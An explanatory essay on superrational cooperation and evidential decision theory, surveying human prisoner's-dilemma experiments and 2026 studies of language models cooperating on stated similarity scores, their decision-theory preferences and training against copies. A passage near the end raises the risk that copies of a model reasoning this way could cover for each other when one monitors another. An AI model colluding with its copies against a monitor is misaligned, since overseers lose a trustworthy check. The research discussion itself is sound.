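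Shafir and Tversky had two other explanations. The first was that people who don't know the other player's move don't consider each possible move separately. A student who looks at the whole table sees that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, and may never notice that defecting earns more in each column. Once the student learns the other player's move, only one column matters, and the advantage of defecting is obvious. The second explanation was "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though their choice could influence the other player's, though they don't believe it can. In a related experiment on Newcomb's problem, about two thirds of the students took one box.

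The percentages alone aren't enough to tell which account is right. Varying how similar the players are would help. An evidential reasoner should cooperate more readily with someone who thinks similarly, whereas a student who hasn't worked through the cases has no particular reason to.

### Similarity, projection and Kantian motives

The psychologist Ilan Fischer built a theory on this idea in *Friend or Foe* (2009). It predicts that people cooperate when they think the chance of the other player making the same choice exceeds a threshold set by the payoffs. If a lone defector gets T, a lone cooperator S, two cooperators R each and two defectors P each, the threshold is

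(T − S) / (T − S + R − P)

With the standard points, this is 5/7, the same as in the evidential calculation for psychological twins. In Fischer's experiments, cooperation depended on both the payoffs and how similar the players felt to each other, as the theory predicts.

But similarity can also make people like each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2004 study in which people were more helpful towards strangers who shared their birthday. A shared birthday isn't evidence of how someone will play a prisoner's dilemma. To show that players are reasoning from similarity, an experimenter has to find that they ignore similarities that don't help predict the other player's choice.

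Another psychologist, Joachim Krueger, argues with Theresa DiDonato and David Freestone in *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* (2012) that social projection, the tendency to expect others to do as we do, can lead self-interested people to cooperate. A player who imagines making either choice expects the other player to make the same one, so cooperating looks better than defecting.

Cooperators tend to expect more cooperation than defectors do, but this has other possible explanations. Someone who already expects cooperation may feel safer cooperating, and someone who has defected may excuse it by deciding that everybody would. A player reasons as Krueger suggests only if they base their expectation on the move they are considering, before they settle on it.

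Kantian motives offer a third explanation, because a Kantian can cooperate without expecting others to do the same. Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger tried to measure such motives in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (2024). Their participants played several versions of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, a trust game, and an ultimatum game, in which one player accepts or refuses the other's offer. Participants also stated what they expected others to do, which let the researchers distinguish people who cooperated because they expected others to from people who cooperated on principle. They found that concern for what would happen if everyone acted alike helped to explain the choices, as did concerns about inequality, and that people differed a good deal in how much weight they gave to each.

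Much human cooperation can be explained by repeated play instead. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when partners were shuffled. Shuffling makes it harder to reward or punish a partner later, but it shouldn't make the players think less alike. So roughly half of the cooperation between fixed partners seems to have depended on meeting the same person again.

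Drescher thinks people already reason implicitly in the way he recommends, and that this partly explains why we are moved by asking how we would like it if others treated us the same way. The 37% who cooperated without knowing the other player's move are consistent with that. Only 16% cooperated after learning that the other player had, which is harder for him to explain because he advises cooperating even when you know that someone like you has cooperated. Most of Shafir and Tversky's cooperators evidently stopped cooperating once they knew. If they were following any theory of choice, it was closer to evidential decision theory than to his. Drescher could answer that a student playing an anonymous game for points isn't in the same frame of mind as a driver who passes a stranded motorist. That may be so, but gratitude and reputation also influence people in ordinary life, which makes it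 very hard to tell what implicit reasoning adds.

### Agents that see a single number

An experimenter can control exactly what machine players know about each other. The programs in Tennenholtz's theory could read each other's full source code, which real AI systems can rarely do. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues asked how much cooperation remains possible if each agent sees only a single number measuring how different the two agents are.

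In their main example, two people each submit an agent to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each person gets 3 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one agent defects, the person who submitted it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each agent has a threshold. It observes the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the total is no larger than its own threshold.

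Suppose both thresholds are 1. The true difference is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate and each side gets 3. You might hope to do better by lowering yours to 0.9:

1. The true difference is now 0.1.
2. Your agent cooperates only if 0.1 plus the noise is at most 0.9, so it cooperates 80% of the time.
3. The other agent cooperates only if 0.1 plus its own noise is at most 1, so it cooperates 90% of the time.
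4. In this game, each defection by your agent gains you 1 point and each defection by the other costs you 3. You gain 0.2 and lose 0.3, so your average falls from 3 to 2.9.

Lowering your agent's threshold makes the agent less cooperative, but it also makes it look different from the other agent, which responds to that difference. By the same calculation, no other threshold does better for you, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to have a threshold of 1.

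The result depends on the temptation to defect being mild. With the standard points, a lone defector gets 5, and the same change would raise your average from 3 to 3.08. Full cooperation would then require smaller noise or a different kind of noise. The original example also has other equilibria. Two agents with thresholds of 0.5 cooperate half the time, and two with thresholds of 0 or less never cooperate.

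Oesterheld and colleagues also proved a folk theorem. With a suitable measure of difference, agents that see only a single number for how different they are can reach any outcome that gives both players more than their minimax payoffs. This is roughly what full access to each other's programs allows. The proof uses a measure that is 0 if the other agent follows the agreed policy and 1 otherwise, so the number can trigger punishment. Like access to programs, this permits lopsided deals. But if the measure meets a few natural conditions, such as never rating a different policy as closer to yours than an exact copy, these deals are ruled out in a class of symmetric games that includes this one, and the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff. Similarity favours equal terms, unlike readable programs, because two agents that treat each other differently can't be very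 similar.

Such an equilibrium is hard to find by training. When neural networks started out random and took turns learning a best response to each other, they generally ended up defecting. Networks that first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents found equilibria with partial cooperation when they were then trained against each other.

As with readable programs, a causal decision theorist can accept this, because your choice of agent causes the number that the other agent sees. These agents are more like Gauthier's translucent people than Hofstadter's players, who can't observe anything about each other.

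### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that come closer to superrationality. The usual theory of learning agents puts the agent outside the world it is learning about. The agent predicts how the world will respond to each action, but doesn't predict which action it will choose. The agents in this paper are "embedded", meaning they count themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else.

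This changes what they can infer from their own actions. Suppose an embedded agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the other player works exactly as it does, and a 40% chance that the other always defects. It doesn't yet know what it will do. If it supposes that it cooperates, it expects the other to cooperate with probability 60%. If it supposes that it defects, it expects the other to defect too. With the standard points, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1, so it cooperates. The usual kind of agent would defect, because it would assign the same probability to the other player's cooperation whatever it did itself. The way embedded agents make predictions therefore leads them to follow evidential decision theory, without anyone telling them that they resemble the other player.

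They also have a reason to expect other agents to resemble them. The most ambitious agents in the paper start by considering every universe that a computer could simulate, and give simpler universes more weight. A universe with two similar agents is simpler than one with two unrelated agents, because a program can describe the agent once and use the description twice. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents expect similarity because of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Real AI systems could also expect similarity for more ordinary reasons, such as being built from the same base model.

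Their main theorem is that these agents come close to an equilibrium in which each does the best it can given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked with the others'. The theorem requires the true universe to be among those the agent considers possible, which is difficult when the universe contains other agents who are predicting it. It also doesn't guarantee that the beliefs about the links are right. For example, an agent that always defects gets no direct evidence about what its partner does when the agent cooperates. Like Drescher, they give no account of what would be the case if an agent acted otherwise, though their agent has a definite prior to use instead.

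### Nine language models and a similarity score

In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues tested the idea on existing language models. They told each model to earn as many points as it could in a single prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 2 points each, and two defectors got 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got nothing. The researchers also told the model that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, and defined this as how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions when facing the same strategic problem. They added that both agents were independently trying to maximise their own points and saw the same information.

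The researchers raised the score from 0% to 100% in steps of ten and collected ten answers from each model at each step. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. With the scores, the nine models behaved as follows:

| Model | Response as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B** | a sudden switch from always defecting to always cooperating |
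| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20** | the same change, spread over several steps |
| **Qwen 3.5 27B** | from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | cooperation climbs to 70% at a score of 80%, then falls back to none |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | defects at every score |
| **GPT-4o** | mixes both moves at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

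The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly because they calculated it would earn them more, not out of generosity, which is hard to rule out with people. The researchers had another model check each answer for seventeen kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model at every score, while concern for the joint total hardly appeared. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers.

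Most models treated the score, s, as the chance that the other agent would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting 1, so the threshold is 50%. A few answers assumed instead that an agent that didn't match would make the opposite choice to the model's, which puts the threshold at 75%. In one such answer, at a score of 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued cooperating at 1.6 and defecting at 1.4. The prompt doesn't specify which assumption to use, and the same ambiguity led to the different thresholds of 1/3 and 5/7 in the standard game.

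An argument that Hofstadter's critics would recognise explains why Claude's cooperation collapsed at the highest similarity scores. In one answer at 100%, Claude reasoned that defection is dominant, that an identical reasoner would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. GPT-5.4 mini argued the same way. A model that has already decided that defection is rational will treat greater similarity as stronger evidence that the other player will defect. At 80%, Claude sometimes calculated the odds instead of asking what was rational.

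Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no real difference to the results. When cooperation was worth more to the other player, which lowered the calculated threshold to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma started cooperating almost always at scores of 10% to 30%. Gemini switched more sharply at 50% when it had more time to reason. These results are what one would expect if the models were calculating the payoffs.

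Other changes to the prompt affected the models' choices, though they should not have affected a model that was calculating the best choice. When the agents were described by how different they were instead of how similar (20% different rather than 80% similar, for example), Gemma defected unless the difference was zero, and Claude always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when they were told only that a similarity score existed but was currently unavailable.

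### A similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues turned the models' usual calculation into a new kind of equilibrium, the similarity equilibrium. In it, no player can gain by changing strategy if the other makes the same change with probability b and otherwise keeps the same strategy. If b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy. If b is 1, everyone changes together, so a strategy is an equilibrium only if it is the best one for everyone to adopt.

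With the payoffs from their experiment, two players who both intend to cooperate get 2 each. If you switch to defecting, you get 1 if the other player follows you, which happens with probability b, and 3 otherwise. That averages 3 − 2b, which is less than 2 when b is above 1/2. If both intend to defect, each gets 1, and switching to cooperation gets you 2b on average, which is more than 1 when b is above 1/2. So mutual defection is the only equilibrium when b is below 1/2, and mutual cooperation is the only one when b is above 1/2.

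The standard table is less tidy. A complete switch from cooperating to defecting is worth 5(1 − b) + b = 5 − 4b, so mutual cooperation withstands it from a similarity of 1/2. But the definition also allows partial switches. Suppose you start to defect with a small probability e. The other player then defects with probability be, and you can expect

3 + (2 − 3b)e − be²

When e is small, this is more than 3 if b is below 2/3. At b = 0.6, for example, defecting one time in six raises your average to about 3.02. When you defect, the other player usually cooperates, so you usually get 5 points. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only when b is at least 2/3. By a similar calculation, mutual defection is an equilibrium only when b is at most 1/4. Between these values, both players randomise, cooperating with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which is two thirds when b is 1/2. Partial switches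 do not change the threshold in Kundu's own game because defecting there gains 1 point whatever the other player does.

This equilibrium describes the models' behavior well in the two-player dilemma but less well in other games. In a game where three players can each pay into a shared pot, the threshold is again 50% similarity, because each additional contributor adds the same amount to your payoff. But DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42% of the time, Claude never contributed, and only Gemini contributed at high rates when similarity was 60% or more. The models may have based their choices on the chance that both other players would contribute. That chance is only 25% at 50% similarity, but a contribution from just one of them still raises the payoff.

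In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each would rather the other swerved, a low score had the most striking effect. At 0% similarity, Gemma always drove straight on. The reasoning is that a driver who is completely different from you won't do what you do, so it is safe not to swerve. This takes "0% similar" to mean "always opposite", which is a large assumption.

### Scores that mean something and scores that don't

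So far, the prompts had given the scores as numbers without a source. Kundu and colleagues next told the models where a score came from. Some sources were relevant, such as answers to questions about Newcomb's problem or earlier play in the same game. Others were remote, including a survey of everyday interests that asks how much you would like to drive a bus. Two were pure noise, where the score compared coin tosses or dice rolls that an outside process made for each model.

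The models hardly distinguished between meaningful and meaningless scores, although the prompt encouraged them to. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the scores compared coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that the coins and dice meant nothing, but when the meaningless score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. The models behaved like the people who helped strangers with the same birthday.

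This limits what the first experiment shows. A model that cooperates at 80% similarity because it has worked out the expected payoffs is following the evidential argument. But a model that also cooperates when the similarity is in coin tosses is reaching that argument's conclusion without its premise, since the tosses don't make the other agent's choice any more likely to match its own. Anyone who could invent a high score could get such a model to cooperate and then exploit it.

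The researchers also measured real similarity between five of the models by comparing their answers to four sets of questions, then had the models play using those similarity scores. The average payoffs depended heavily on the questions. With scores based on moral dilemmas or personality tests, pairs of models averaged about 1.72 points, 72% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. With scores based on a very hard exam, they averaged 1.02 points, because the models' answers differed so much that nearly all the models defected.

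When the models judged similarity for themselves by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they found a strong resemblance almost everywhere, even on the exam. Average payoffs with exam-based scores rose to 1.62. The best version, in which models read only each other's explanations on the personality test, reached 1.80, matching enforceable contracts in a comparison of ways to make models cooperate. But the models' exam answers hadn't changed, so the extra cooperation there came from judging similarity generously.

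Kundu and colleagues mention two related experiments from 2026. One found that cooperation depends on whether a model expects the other to reach the same conclusion, not on whether the two are the same model. In the other, Meulemans and colleagues let language models infer their similarity from full records of earlier play. These records give a model better evidence of similarity than a percentage alone, but they also let it learn other things about its partner.

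Results of this kind cannot show that the cooperating models were right, because the rival theories disagree only about choices that nobody made. Kundu and colleagues therefore offer their equilibrium as a description of behaviour, and say they are unlikely to settle whether an ideal agent should follow it.

Experiments can test the premise that similar agents make similar choices. If copies of a model nearly always match, and dissimilar models match no more often than chance, then someone who already accepts evidential reasoning knows when to use it. Experiments can also show that the argument persuades. Most of Hofstadter's friends didn't reach it, whereas six of nine language models did after one extra paragraph in the prompt. The models had an advantage, however, because their training text included forty years of writing about this problem.

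### What the models say about decision theory

Researchers have also asked models directly which theory they prefer. Oesterheld and others wrote a test for this called DTBench. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, says it has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends in some case, and 130 about what the model itself would favour. Random guessing scores 40% on the first set, while *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 98%, so the best models now understand the theories about as well as the test can measure.

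Oesterheld and others found in 2024 that the language models that best understand Newcomb-like problems also tend to favour evidential decision theory over causal decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports the same pattern in the company's recent models. It adds that models agree with evidential decision theory more when they spend more effort on a question. By contrast, most of the decision theorists in the PhilPapers survey favoured taking both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends.

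"Evidential" may be the wrong label, because most of the questions only distinguish causal decision theory from its rivals. Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had worked out what functional decision theory or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90, it concluded that functional and evidential decision theory agreed, and it always chose the answer they recommended. In the other 12, it thought that functional decision theory agreed with causal decision theory, and it chose the answer they recommended in 10.

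One of those cases involves blackmail. A perfect predictor knows whether your company faces a scandal that would cost $150 million. It sends you a letter asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and you will pay, or there is a scandal and you won't. Once you have the letter, paying means there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory recommends it. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal, and a company known to refuse gets the letter only when there is one. Mythos 5 refused to pay. It recognised the case from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they recommend refusing, and named that as the expected answer. Anthropic notes that the model may have been responding partly to the sense that it was being tested.

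Other informal tests had similar results. *Every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that models from early 2026 took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in Skyrms's case. Functional decision theory recommends both choices, but neither causal nor evidential decision theory does. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked which theory is correct, each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. Because the models were trained on much the same text, their agreement is weak evidence that the theory is true, but better evidence that they would think alike in a dilemma, which superrational cooperation requires.

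Anthropic runs these tests because the results may indicate how future models will treat copies of themselves. Models that reason evidentially could cooperate with each other without contact. That might make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them, but it might also make it unsafe to use one copy to monitor another, since the two could cover for each other.

### Training against copies

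A model's view of decision theory can change in training. In the experiment on Kimi K2.6, the researchers had the model play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. The games were presented as stories, such as one about two market stalls deciding whether to hold or cut their prices. Each player gained 1 if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

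The training took sixteen answers to the same story, scored each by how it would do on average against the other fifteen, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect:

- A cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and averages about −0.07.
- A defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, and averages about 1.07.
- The group's average is 0.5, so training reinforces defection.

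A group of sixteen cooperators would average 1, twice as much. But the training compares answers within a group, where a defector never does worse than a cooperator. Like causal decision theory, the training treats each answer as a separate move against opponents whose behaviour is fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues had seen their networks come to defect when each learned its best response to the other.

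Before training, Kimi reasoned at length about the stalls, wavered, and decided to hold its price because an identical copy would do the same. After 70 steps of training, it had learned to defect. It was also 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On the DTBench questions about attitudes, 24 answers changed from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 changed the other way.

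The researchers think companies are very unlikely to train models on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly, and they don't know how strong the effect would be in more realistic training. The change in Kimi's stated opinion was also rather shallow. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi answered yes in 18 of 20 attempts after training, and never before it. When asked whether LessWrong, whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, the trained model again reasoned in favour of cooperation and never answered yes.
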